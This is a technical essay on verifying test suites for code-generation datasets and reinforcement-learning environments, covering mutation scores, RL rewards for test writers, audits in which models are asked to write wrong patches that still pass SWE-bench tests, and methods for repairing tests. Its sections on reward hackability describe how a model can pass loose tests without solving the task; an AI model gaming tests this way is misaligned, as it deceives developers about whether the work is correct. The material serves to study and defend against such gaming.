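In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults from five Java programs. They compared the developers' tests from before and after each fix, and analyzed suites that testing tools had generated within a fixed time. Killing mutants had a moderate to strong correlation with detecting the real fault. This correlation was stronger than the one for line coverage, and it remained significant when they controlled for coverage.

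Mike Papadakis and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2018, using 231 of the same faults. For each fault, they pooled the developers' tests with generated ones and drew 10,000 random suites of fixed sizes and 10,000 of random size. They also found a moderate to strong correlation when they ignored suite size, but it was negligible to weak among suites of the same size. They found the same pattern in four C programs, and concluded that suite size was the real explanation for fault detection.

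Chen and colleagues object to this design for the same reason as before. There is also another reason to expect weak correlations at a fixed suite size. If only two of 400 tests reveal a certain fault, a random suite of 40 will include at least one of them about 19% of the time. Whether it does is mostly luck and may have little to do with the small differences in mutation score among suites of 40 tests.

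Chen and colleagues also built suites for the 231 faults by adding a test only if it increased coverage or killed another mutant. The suites that killed more mutants detected the real faults more often than those built for coverage, but they were also substantially larger, so it isn't clear whether mutants lead to better tests or just to more of them. A dataset developer benefits either way, since running a few more tests usually takes little compute. The distinction matters when comparing two models that write tests, so each model should write the same number of tests per problem.

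### A perfect score for the wrong rule

All these studies used established programs, with real bug fixes or developers' own tests to compare against. The discount item has neither. The table shows what four mutants of its wrong reference solution return, and which tests kill them:

| Change to the reference solution | Test at 50, expects 50 | Test at 200, expects 180 | Test at 100, expects 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
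| "at least 100" becomes "more than 100" | 50 | 180 | 100, killed |
| the threshold moves from 100 to 101 | 50 | 180 | 100, killed |
| the discount rises from 10% to 20% | 50 | 160, killed | 80, killed |
| every order gets the discount | 45, killed | 180 | 90 |

The tests at 50 and 200 kill two of the four mutants, for a score of 50%. Adding the test at 100 raises the score to 100% by killing the other two. But one of those two is the correct program, since the statement gives a discount only on orders over 100, and the other is also correct if all orders are in whole dollars.

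A correct test at 100 would expect a price of 100. The reference solution returns 90, so this test fails in the first step, before any mutant runs. The pipeline would then discard the test, or the whole item.

If the developer corrects both the reference solution and the test at 100, then applies the same four changes, the suite kills three of the mutants. The mutant with its threshold at 101 survives because it differs from the reference only for orders over 100 and up to 101, and no test uses an order in that range. The corrected item therefore scores 75%, less than the wrong one. This gap depends on the choice of mutants. With a fifth mutant that moves the threshold to 99, both versions would score 80%.

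A mutation score measures how sensitive a test suite is to changes in the reference solution. It provides no evidence that the solution is right, so a developer who ranked items by score could even put wrong ones first.

Surviving mutants can still help find such errors. If the tests use only orders of 50 and 200, the mutant "more than 100" survives, although it gives a different result from the reference at exactly 100. The developer can ask someone who has seen only the statement what an order of 100 should cost. If the answer is 100, the reference is wrong. The developer should ask before adding a test that kills the mutant, because once it is killed, nothing will mark this input as doubtful.

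### Rewarding test writers for killed mutants

Developers also use mutants to decide which tests to write. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that generates mutants, looks for equivalent ones and has a language model write tests. Meta applied it to thousands of Android classes, and engineers accepted over 70% of the tests. Many of the accepted tests ran no new lines but considerably improved the mutation score. The engineers' review is an important safeguard because a reader may notice that a test expects the wrong result.

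Other researchers use killed mutants as a reward in reinforcement learning, where nobody reads each test. In *MIST-RL*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that many model-written tests are redundant. When CodeRM-8B, a model trained to write tests, wrote 20 for each problem, the first five accounted for over 85% of the final mutation score. Zhu and colleagues trained this model further, rewarding each test that kills mutants no earlier test has killed, and penalizing each test that kills no new mutants or fails on the reference solution.

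On HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, the trained model killed 74.0% of the mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B killed 45.5% with an average of 7.6 tests. One problem is to decide whether a list can be sorted by rotating it, and a mutant of its solution skips rotations by one position. CodeRM-8B's long examples did not expose this fault, but the trained model's test with the two-element list [2, 1] did.

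Zhu and colleagues then used the tests to choose among ten candidate programs for each problem. The chosen program was correct on 48.8% of problems with the new model's tests and 45.7% with CodeRM-8B's, while a perfect choice would have reached 70.1%. The gain of 28.5 points in mutation score thus came with a gain of about three points in choosing correct programs, and only 1.2 points when there were 20 candidates.

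This may be because the model writes each suite while looking at one of the candidates, which may be wrong. In training, it learned to write tests that the program in its prompt would pass, which is sensible if that program is a trusted solution. But with the wrong discount program, training would penalize the correct test at 100 and reward the test that expects 90. The model could learn to copy expected results from the code instead of working them out from the problem statement.

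Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write the whole suite at once. Most of a suite's reward is

$$q = 0.2 \times \text{share of tests that pass on the reference} + 0.8 \times \text{mutation score}$$

A suite earns a bonus unless another suite in its GRPO group beats it, either by scoring higher with no more tests or by scoring the same with fewer. Each test also gets its own credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0. Subtracting the mean share of 0.14 gives them credits of +0.26, −0.12 and −0.14.

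After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model killed 49.9% of the mutants across 2,126 Python functions, using an average of 2.6 tests. The same model trained with MIST-RL's method killed 31.3% with 4.7 tests. But only 68.8% of the tests from Huang and colleagues' model passed on the reference solution, compared with 72.7% for MIST-RL. In a 27-billion-parameter version, the mutation score rose to 61.0% while the share of passing tests fell to 60.1%. A dataset developer would have to remove the failing tests, including some correct ones wherever the reference solution is wrong.

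Huang and colleagues also estimated how many tests a function needs. They sampled suites of different sizes for 100 functions and found the point after which more tests added little to the mutation score. The median was three tests, with a range of one to 14, and neither the function's length nor its complexity predicted the number. A pipeline that asks for the same number of tests on every problem will therefore leave some functions poorly tested and give others extra tests that add little and may be wrong.

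In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) come closest to solving the problem of the correct mutant. They train an agent to repair issues in software repositories and write tests for its own patches. Fixed operators and a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, produce variants of each patch. The training procedure runs the benchmark's own tests on these variants, excludes any that pass, and rewards the agent for rejecting the others. It also counts the agent's other failed patches for the same issue as wrong programs, and deducts reward if the agent's test accepts a wrong patch or rejects a right one. With a trusted test at 100, this procedure would show that the discount program is wrong and would not reward the agent for rejecting the correct mutant.

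After this training, the agent solved 43.0% of 270 held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified, up from 35.2%. An agent rewarded only for correct patches solved 39.6%. Before training, the agent's median test contained no assertions, the statements that compare a result with an expected one, so it could reject a patch only if the code crashed. After training, the median was 11 assertions. In a further experiment, Mohsin and colleagues also penalized individual assertions for rejecting correct patches, which raised the share of correct alternatives that the tests accepted from 78% to 84%.

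Mutation testing is slow because each test may have to run on every mutant. Huang and colleagues cut the time to score a suite from about 110 seconds to one, mainly by preparing the mutants in advance. Bruches and colleagues skip the runs and train a model to predict from the code whether a new test will work, increase coverage and kill more mutants. The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.69. This may be enough to choose which tests to run first, but it is too low for a final decision.

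### Which faults to plant

A suite can kill every mutant and still miss the mistakes that models actually make. Mohsin and colleagues measured this by testing their agent on wrong programs that differed more and more from those in its training:

| Source of the wrong programs | Rejected before reinforcement learning | Rejected after |
|---|---|---|
| operators used in training | 80% | 91% |
| operators not used in training | 73% | 84% |
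| a model not used in training | 68% | 79% |
| real failed repairs by other systems | 62% | 74% |

Training helped by about the same amount in every row. But the agent missed 9% of the familiar mutants and 26% of the real failed repairs, so testing it only on familiar mutants would underestimate how often it misses wrong programs.

The source of the mutants used in training made a difference too:

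| Mutants used in training | Training issues on which the tests killed every mutant | New mutants detected later | Held-out issues solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed operators only | 100% | 66% | 40.4% |
| also from a weak model | 99% | 71% | 41.1% |
| also from a model in the agent's family | 95% | 78% | 41.9% |
| also from Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 85% | 43.0% |

The easiest mutants gave a perfect result in training but the worst result on new mutants. Claude Opus 4.8 produced better mutants than the model from the agent's own family, but it is also a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show how much using a different family helps.

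Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, compared the mistakes of models and people. They collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong human submissions per problem. When they mapped the patterns of failure, the models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors spread widely. Tests built mainly from model-written data missed many more human bugs than model bugs.

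Such tests miss some model errors too. Ma and colleagues submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a practice site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Ma and colleagues give no sample size, so these figures are only a rough guide. LiveCodeBench takes its expected outputs from known correct solutions, which suggests that the main problem was missing inputs rather than wrong expected outputs.

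Adding more inputs of the same kind helps less and less, because they tend to catch the same faults. Ma and colleagues approximate the chance that n tests detect a wrong program as

$$P(\text{detected}) \approx 1 - (1 - p)^{\,n / (1 + (n - 1)\rho)}$$

where p is the average chance that one test detects it and ρ is the average correlation between the tests. Suppose p is 0.2 and ρ is 0.1. Fifty tests then detect about 85% of wrong programs and a hundred detect about 87%, and the rate never rises above 89%. Fifty independent tests would detect almost all of them. The formula is a simplification, but detection levelled off in a similar way in their experiments with random inputs.

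To get more varied tests, Ma and colleagues developed SAGA, a method that gives a language model ten correct human solutions to a problem and wrong submissions paired with the same person's later corrections. The model looks for inputs that distinguish each wrong version from the corrected one, and a trusted solution supplies the expected outputs. On 270 recent problems, 50 SAGA tests rejected 90.6% of the wrong human submissions, compared with 81.1% for 50 tests with random inputs.

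But SAGA's tests rejected every known wrong submission on only 32.6% of the problems, compared with 16.7% for random inputs. Each problem had about 41 wrong submissions on average. If the tests had missed each submission independently, they would have rejected all 41 on only about 2% of the problems, so the misses must be concentrated in certain problems. A dataset with a good average detection rate can still contain many problems on which a model could repeatedly earn rewards for wrong programs.

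Correct solutions couldn't replace the wrong submissions. When Ma and colleagues left out the wrong submissions and doubled the number of correct solutions, the share of Codeforces problems on which the tests rejected every wrong submission fell from 47.1% to 38.7%. Mixing random tests from two model families also helped. Averaged over suites of up to 50 tests, DeepSeek-V3's tests rejected every wrong submission on about 20% of Codeforces problems, Qwen2.5-72B's on 17%, and a mixture of the two on 26%.

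Huang and colleagues also checked their results against human mistakes by replacing the mutants with wrong human submissions to contest problems. Their model's tests rejected 44.6% of these submissions, compared with 32.4% for MIST-RL's method and 11.6% for the untrained model. So training on artificial mutants improved the detection of real mistakes, at least where the reference solutions were trustworthy.

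Newly invented problems have no human submissions, so the developer of a synthetic dataset has to find wrong programs elsewhere. The most relevant source is the model that will train on the dataset, since the tests will have to judge its programs. Failed attempts by other model families add variety, and simple mutants take so little compute that the developer can use them on every item. Models can also write wrong programs designed to pass the tests. Someone has to confirm, without relying on the reference solution, that all these programs are wrong, or the correct discount program will count as a fault. It also makes sense to keep one source hidden while the tests are being written and use it only to measure them, because detection rates on faults the test writer has already seen are likely to be too high.

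## Searching for wrong programs that pass, and repairing the tests

A developer can show a model the task and its tests and ask for a wrong program that passes, instead of making small changes to the reference solution. Each such program exposes a specific gap in the tests, which a new test might close.

### The audit step by step

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran this kind of audit on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The procedure has six steps:

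1. Ask a model for programs that pass the tests without solving the task.
2. Run them and keep the ones that pass.
3. Run each of these and the reference solution on new inputs, and compare the results.
4. Decide whether each difference breaks a requirement in the problem statement.
5. If it does, write a test that should block the wrong program.
6. Run the new test on both programs. Keep it only if the reference passes and the wrong program fails.

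In Rajan's version, the attacking model sees the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. It must not simply return the gold patch, and it proposes up to three patches per task. For the third step, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that tries 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the issue covers. The script runs twice on the gold patch, and any input whose results differ between the two runs doesn't count.

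With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed the tests, covering 14 of the 49 tasks. Five of the 25 were the gold patch with at most trivial changes, and two more behaved like it on every input. The other 18 behaved differently from the gold patch and covered 11 tasks, or 22.4%. If all 25 had been counted, the share of tasks would have been 28.6%.

The comparison mattered even more when the attacker couldn't see the gold patch. In that version, 31% of the passing patches from Claude Sonnet 5.5 were the real fix, and the attacker named one of them "minimal true fix". When a correct fix is only a line or two long, it may be the easiest way to pass the tests.

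### Why the rate also describes the attacker

Given the same prompt as Sonnet 4 and unchanged tests, Sonnet 5.5 found passing patches that differed from the reference on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%. It found such a patch on 35 tasks in at least one run, so it missed some of those tasks in every run.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, searched all 500 tasks in the same benchmark by changing the gold patch, both with fixed mutation operators and with GPT-5-mini. The results cover almost the whole range of possible answers:

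| Source of the wrong patches | Tasks whose tests accepted at least one |
|---|---|
| fixed mutation operators | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the gold patch | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch | 32.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, changing the gold patch | 76.0% |

Li and colleagues allowed more attempts per task, and relied on a model and code comparisons to remove changes that didn't affect behaviour, so their rows aren't strictly comparable with the others. Even among the three Claude rows, the rate more than doubles with a stronger attacker, and falls by almost half when that attacker can't see the gold patch. A low rate can therefore mean strong tests or a weak attacker. To compare two datasets, a developer needs to use the same attacker, prompt and number of attempts on both. For a training set, the 32.0%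 is probably the most relevant kind of figure, because the model in training won't see the gold patch either.

Rajan also tried to confirm the audit against the results of 134 systems that had taken the benchmark. Their solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because an attacker can only exploit a task if it can write a patch that passes, and such tasks are easier for everyone. When Rajan pooled the three attacker runs and compared exploitable tasks only with other passable ones, a modest effect remained.

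### Deciding whether a difference matters

A reference solution does many things that nobody asked for, such as choosing the wording of a message or the order of a list. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe this with three nested sets of behaviour:

$$B(\text{tests}) \subseteq B(\text{statement}) \subseteq B(\text{reference})$$

The tests check part of what the statement requires, and the reference does everything the statement requires and more. A program that passes the tests is still wrong if it fails a requirement they don't check. If it differs from the reference only in behavior the statement doesn't require, it is a valid alternative. Running the programs can show that they differ, but not whether the difference violates the statement. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, for which reviewers could confirm only 28.6% of the differing patches as wrong.

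If Rajan counts only differences on inputs that the issue covers, the rates fall from 22.4% to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and from 57.8% to 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

The same narrowing happened in training data. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into real projects, and its developers released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's work) that had been used to fine-tune a model. Each trajectory was in the set because its patch passed the tests. Rajan compared patches that weren't copies of the gold patch with it, using one patch per task from 12 repositories:

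| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| compared by execution | 873 | 100% |
| differed from the gold patch on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| differed on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgment, and labeled 91 of the other differences harmless and 18 unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5, without access to those verdicts, labeled 56 of the 60 wrong fixes as wrong, along with 32 other patches. The rate is 10.5% if either model's label is enough to count a patch as wrong, and 6.4% if both must label it wrong. The wrong fixes included a patch that handled only the case in the test and one that removed security checks from a login service.

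The way reviewers judge answers can change the result far more than that. On DeepSWE, a benchmark with original tasks and hand-written tests, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of the passing answers they examined. Rajan rejected 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches, although 542 of them (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models screened these differences and agreed that 47 patches were wrong. A stricter review confirmed 12 of those, which make up the 0.9%, and left 15 undecided. Yao and colleagues used one reviewing agent, which checked each new test against the instructions. The two audits covered different sets of answers, but the way they judged differences probably explains much of the gap. Each figure should therefore be quoted with the rule used to decide which answers were wrong.

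### Writing a test that blocks the wrong program

A test written to reject a wrong program that passes the existing tests can also reject a correct one. In Rajan's main repair run, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 111 such tests. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six failing tests from another run and found a bug in each, such as a wrong import or an assertion that reversed the function's documented behavior.

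A judge model's verdicts were a poor substitute for running the tests. Over four runs, the judge predicted 92 times that a new test would block the wrong patch it targeted. Execution could check 61 of these predictions, and only 31 were right. Of the other 30 tests, 14 failed on the gold patch, and 16 passed on both the gold patch and the wrong patch, so they did not block the wrong one. In the run without any execution check, the judge rated seven of eight tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

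Running the tests also exposed two faults in the audit's code, neither of which had caused an error message. A later run had overwritten a results file, so the test writer received different wrong patches from the ones Rajan had verified. A script also applied only the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. A pipeline should stop if a patch doesn't apply in full, and should store each wrong program with the test meant to block it.

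Repair worked much better on a larger scale when new tests were judged by running them. Rajan extended the search through the SWE-smith trajectories and found 324 wrong fixes. For 290 of them, a model wrote a test that the reference passed and the wrong fix failed.

Liu and colleagues report repairing 4,909 of 5,351 loose test suites, a similar success rate. But they required only that the new tests pass on the gold patch and fail on the original buggy code. After producing the suites, they also checked whether a wrong patch fails the new tests, but on only 20 tasks. Their improved training results suggest that the new tests helped, but don't show how many of the gaps the tests closed.

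### Keeping other correct programs

A test can meet both conditions in the sixth step and still reject a correct solution. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 619 tasks with an average of about 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches each. The best configuration, with GPT-5.6-sol, wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference for 59.29% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21% of tasks. On average, they rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

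Patches counted as correct if they passed the official tests, so some of these errors may be in the official tests instead. In one case that Lu and colleagues examined, the official and generated tests disagreed over two details missing from the issue. Still, the low acceptance rate shows that accepting one correct program is weak evidence that a new test is sound.

Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the reference without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or restructuring a loop, and discard any new test that a rewritten version fails. This catches tests that depend on superficial details of the reference, but not tests that depend on its whole approach, which every rewritten version shares.

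*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which another agent tries to solve the task honestly after each repair, and the repair is rejected if that agent fails. One experiment saved computation by checking repairs with the reference solution alone, and nobody noticed at the time that a repair had blocked a legitimate way of compiling code.

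They also repeat the attack after each repair, because closing one gap often leaves others open. On 77 terminal tasks, this cut a stronger attacker's success rate from 39% to 17%.

### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which two groups then reviewed. Agents that could run code found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), with a researcher making the final decision. Software engineers, five to each task, found 249 (34.1%).

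The engineers and the agents overlapped on 74% of the types of flaw that the agents reported. They differed most on tests that check too little and so let wrong programs pass. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Both groups may have undercounted it, because they reviewed only the flagged tasks and the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts. A task that wrongly accepts every program has no failed attempts to record. The two reviews also weren't fully independent, because the engineers could consult the agents' analysis after forming a first opinion.

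Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, went on to repair the benchmark. They changed 391 tasks and removed 89, or 480 of the 731 in total:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| faulty grading setup or environment | 228 | 19 |
| tests require something the statement leaves out | 119 | 22 |
| statement gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 |
| statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
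| tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| other | 15 | 6 |

For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, so the 66% figure doesn't show how many tasks were broken in OpenAI's sense.

Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flagged problems. When they edited a statement, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or the reference wrote a solution from the new text. The engineers kept the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check is good evidence that a correct solution can pass, but it doesn't show that wrong ones fail. The engineers didn't write new tests for the tasks they identified as having weak test suites, and removed nearly all of those tasks.

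Many weak test suites remained in the repaired benchmark. Rajan attacked 100 of its 642 tasks and confirmed that wrong patches passed on 23. On another 35, a patch passed but Rajan's checks couldn't establish whether it was correct. Dan and colleagues had compared the task statements with the tests and studied why ordinary attempts failed, which is a good way to find false negatives. Developers also need to attack the tests, because that is better suited to finding false positives.

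### Flaws in evaluation sets and in training sets

Grading errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average score. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited their own Python benchmark, then regraded the same stored programs. The verdict changed for 170 of 1,890 programs, but 83 of these no longer passed and 87 now did, so the average score only moved from 91.0% to 91.2%. The gap between the best and worst models, however, grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

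False positives and false negatives don't cancel out in training, because a false positive encourages a mistake on one problem while a false negative discourages a correct answer to another. Both are common in the training tasks that Liu and colleagues examined. Besides the loose suites, 17.6% of 17,861 tasks had tests that rejected a correct patch that differed from the reference.

One of the three sources, Scale-SWE, resembles a synthetic dataset in that a model writes the problem statement from the tests. Of its accepted tasks, 11.8% needed a missing requirement added, compared with 26.6% in SWE-rebench, another of the sources. But matching the statement to the tests doesn't make the tests stronger, and 35.5% of Scale-SWE's test suites accepted a wrong patch, compared with 21.8% of SWE-rebench's.

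These figures describe what the tests would allow, which can differ a lot from how often wrong programs actually pass. In R2E-Gym, Liu and colleagues' third source, 28% of the tasks had loose tests, but Rajan judged 5.4% of the patches in a sample of its fine-tuning data to be wrong fixes, and 2.3% in another collection, Open-SWE-Traces. A model trying to solve a task won't usually look for gaps in the tests, although reinforcement learning may lead it to use them more often. For fine-tuning data, the developer should mainly check the programs already selected, but for reinforcement learning the gaps matter too, since later versions of the model may find them.

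The engineers' 404 hours average about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks. At that rate, 100,000 training items would take about 55,000 hours. Rajan's comparisons on the SWE-smith patches cost about five cents each in model use, so a developer can run them on every item and have people review only the differences that are hard to judge.

### When the reference is wrong

In the discount item, the reference wrongly discounts an order of exactly 100. Suppose the only tests are orders of 50 and 200. The attacker proposes a program that discounts only orders over 100, and it passes both tests. Comparing the two programs on an order of 100 shows that the reference returns 90 and the new program returns 100.

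Someone now has to decide whether the new program or the reference is right. If the reviewing model misreads "over 100" in the same way as the model that wrote the item, it will call the new program wrong. A test that expects 90 for an input of 100 then meets both conditions for a repair, since the reference passes and the supposedly wrong program fails. Adding that test makes the suite reject correct solutions that it accepted before the audit.

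The procedure has no step that would prevent this. Rajan used Claude models for the attacks, the comparisons, the new tests and all the reviews of training data, and no person labelled any of that data. Agreement between Opus and Sonnet is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. If both models overlook a kind of input, the comparison will never include it, and if both misread an issue, the second review will confirm the first.

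Rajan's reference solutions were at least fairly trustworthy, because the gold patch in SWE-smith undoes an inserted bug and so restores the project's original code. A fully synthetic item has no original code to restore. People who audited synthetic tasks from the X-Coder pipeline found that the chosen solution was wrong in about one in eight.

Even reference solutions written by people can be wrong. Liu and colleagues found that the gold patch failed to fix the issue fully in 5.2% of their tasks. They excluded 307 tasks with both a loose test suite and an inadequate gold patch from the repair, because tests can't be validated against a wrong reference. In Siddeeq and colleagues' audit, a second author tried to break the reference solutions. Of 138 tasks, seven had a reference that failed or contradicted its own tests, and five had one with a security flaw. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) describes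 corrections to a scientific coding benchmark in which some expected values had changed only because the same code gave different results in newer software.

An audit by one model family can still show that tests are incomplete. If two programs pass every test but give different results on an input where only one result can be right, the tests fail to check that case, whichever program is correct and whoever wrote them. The finding that 60.7% of SWE-smith patches behaved differently from the reference is of this kind, though many of those differences were harmless. The 6.9% figure depends on the reviewers. Execution can also prove that a new test separates two programs, but not that the correct program is the one that passes.

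The reviewer should therefore see the problem statement, the input and the two outputs, without knowing which output came from the reference. Rajan's review found 15 harmless differences in SWE-smith where the trained model's patch followed the issue more closely than the gold patch did. Each is a reason to correct the statement or the reference, not to write a test that blocks the model's patch.

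Developers should also keep the tests that fail on the reference. Yao and colleagues tell their reviewing agent not to infer requirements from the reference, but the agent sees only tests that the reference has already passed. In a cheaper version of their method, a model revises failing tests until the reference passes them. In the discount item, this could change a correct expected price of 100 to 90. Most failing tests may well be faulty, as the six that Rajan examined were. But if several tests written from the statement alone expect the same result and the reference gives another, a person should check the item before anyone repairs its tests.

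## Adding evidence from outside the model family

An audit by the model family that wrote an item can accept the family's shared mistakes as correct. Evidence from a source that has less in common with the writer is more likely to expose them. This evidence needs to catch three kinds of false agreement: the solution and the tests may rely on the same misreading of the problem statement, omit the same case, or reflect the same gap in knowledge.

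The table lists sources by how much they share with the writer, from most to least. The ratings are rough judgments based on the experiments below.

| Source of evidence | What it still shares with the writer | Breaks a shared misreading? | Finds an overlooked case? | Fills a gap in knowledge? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same model in a fresh context | training and habits | sometimes | often | no | one more session |
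| the same model in another formal language | training and habits | sometimes | sometimes | no | about 1.4 times the tokens of a vote |
| a slow, simple program | training and reading of the statement | no | often | sometimes | one more program; small inputs only |
| properties of any right answer | training and reading of the statement | rarely | often | sometimes | many runs; some properties are false |
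| another model family | much of the training data | sometimes | often | sometimes | a second model of similar ability |
| accepted human programs | test inputs, if a model chooses them | yes | only if an input reaches it | yes | little, but new problems have none |
| a person who reads the statement | only the statement | usually | depends on the time spent | within the person's expertise | minutes to hours per item |

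The first four can all come from the model that wrote the item, so they are easy to add to a pipeline.

### The same model in a fresh context

A fresh context is a new session that contains the problem statement but none of the earlier conversation or code. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much a fresh context helps when the model's own program is wrong. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three Python benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, and the same model then wrote tests for it. A test detected the fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on the benchmark's reference solution.

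Tests written from the task description in a new session detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the same session, after the faulty code. Once a model could see the code, also giving it the description made hardly any difference. Asking it to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap.

In many cases, tests written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less often than tests written with the code visible, but detected more faults. The latter probably used inputs that triggered the faults but had wrong expected results copied from the code. A fresh context without the code prevents this copying. But the description-only tests still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to detect, and perhaps partly because the models repeated their mistakes even without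 seeing the code.

Sion and April turn the idea into rules for software that an agent builds. The builder's own tests never count as evidence. A verifier in a fresh context writes tests from the specification and freezes them before it sees the code. It can then add tests aimed at the code, but it can't change the frozen tests or repair the program. The builder receives only counterexamples (an input, the observed behaviour and the broken requirement), so it can't tailor the program to the tests.

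They distinguish four gaps. The specification may not match what its owner wants, the program may not match the specification, the visible tests may cover only part of the specification, and the real environment may differ from the assumed one. Checking the program against the specification closes only the second gap, and hiding the verifier's tests from the builder addresses the third. The first and fourth require human decisions and experience in use. An invented exercise has no owner, so for it the first gap is only whether the problem statement is unambiguous.

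In an experiment with 46 planted faults, the builder's tests detected 85.1% and the fresh-context verifier's tests detected 95.4%. Most of the detections came from tests written before the verifier saw the code. Writing tests first also exposed ambiguity in one service's specification, which deliberately left open whether to ignore case for letters outside the basic English alphabet. The same-model verifier raised this in most runs when it started from the specification, but never when it saw the code from the start. A dataset developer can do the same with little effort by asking the test writer to list, before seeing a solution, whatever the problem statement leaves open.

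These verifiers also rejected correct programs. Fewer than 1% of the tests were wrong, but requiring programs to pass every test would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs, because one wrong test is enough. Many more tests seemed wrong at first, but Sion and April found that their own software was running them incorrectly. A pipeline should therefore examine a disputed test before dropping the item. Sion and April leave open how to derive tests from a specification without inventing requirements, and how much independence a verifier needs.

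### The same answer in two formal languages

A formal specification states in logic which outputs are right for each input. A program called a solver can check an output against it, or prove that two specifications mean the same thing. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, apply this by having a model express one problem in two quite different ways.

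One problem asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote, eight made the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position exists. Only five were correct, so a vote would choose the wrong specification.

The method cuts ten of the model's specifications into fragments and builds two small languages from them. Both languages can express all ten specifications, but with differently shaped formulas, so the model can't translate its first formula piece by piece. The model writes ten new specifications in each language, and the pipeline accepts a specification only if the solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

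Dai and colleagues then counted how often pairs of wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. Using two languages lowered the rate from 25.2% to 21.9% on HumanEval+, and from 10.1% to 5.7% on LiveCodeBench. Most of the shared mistakes remained on HumanEval+, the easier benchmark. The same model still reads the problem statement, so if it takes "over 100" to include 100, it can write that rule in both languages.

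The method also accepts few items:

| | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| tasks with a correct specification among the first samples | 39.2% | 13.0% |
| tasks for which a vote accepted a specification | 73.3% | 48.8% |
| tasks for which two languages accepted one | 29.8% | 8.8% |

The vote accepted specifications for far more tasks than had a correct candidate, so many of those it accepted must have been wrong. Even with the stricter method, only 50% to 81% of accepted specifications were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. The range for the vote was 28% to 70%. The experiments used small, fast models, and stronger ones might do better. For now, the stricter method suits small sets of items that a developer wants to check closely, since it would discard most of a large dataset.

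### Slow programs and properties

A program that is much too slow to be accepted as an answer can still be useful for checking other answers. *ALGO* (2023) describes asking a model for the most straightforward solution to a contest problem, one that tries every combination of the relevant variables. On small inputs, this program finishes quickly enough to supply the expected outputs for tests.

Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of one or more neighbouring numbers in a list. A common fast method keeps a running total and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. A careless version returns 0 for the list [−3, −1]. A slow program that adds up every run of neighbours returns the correct answer, −1. The slow program needs no clever step, so a mistake or a gap in the model's knowledge of algorithms is less likely to affect it.

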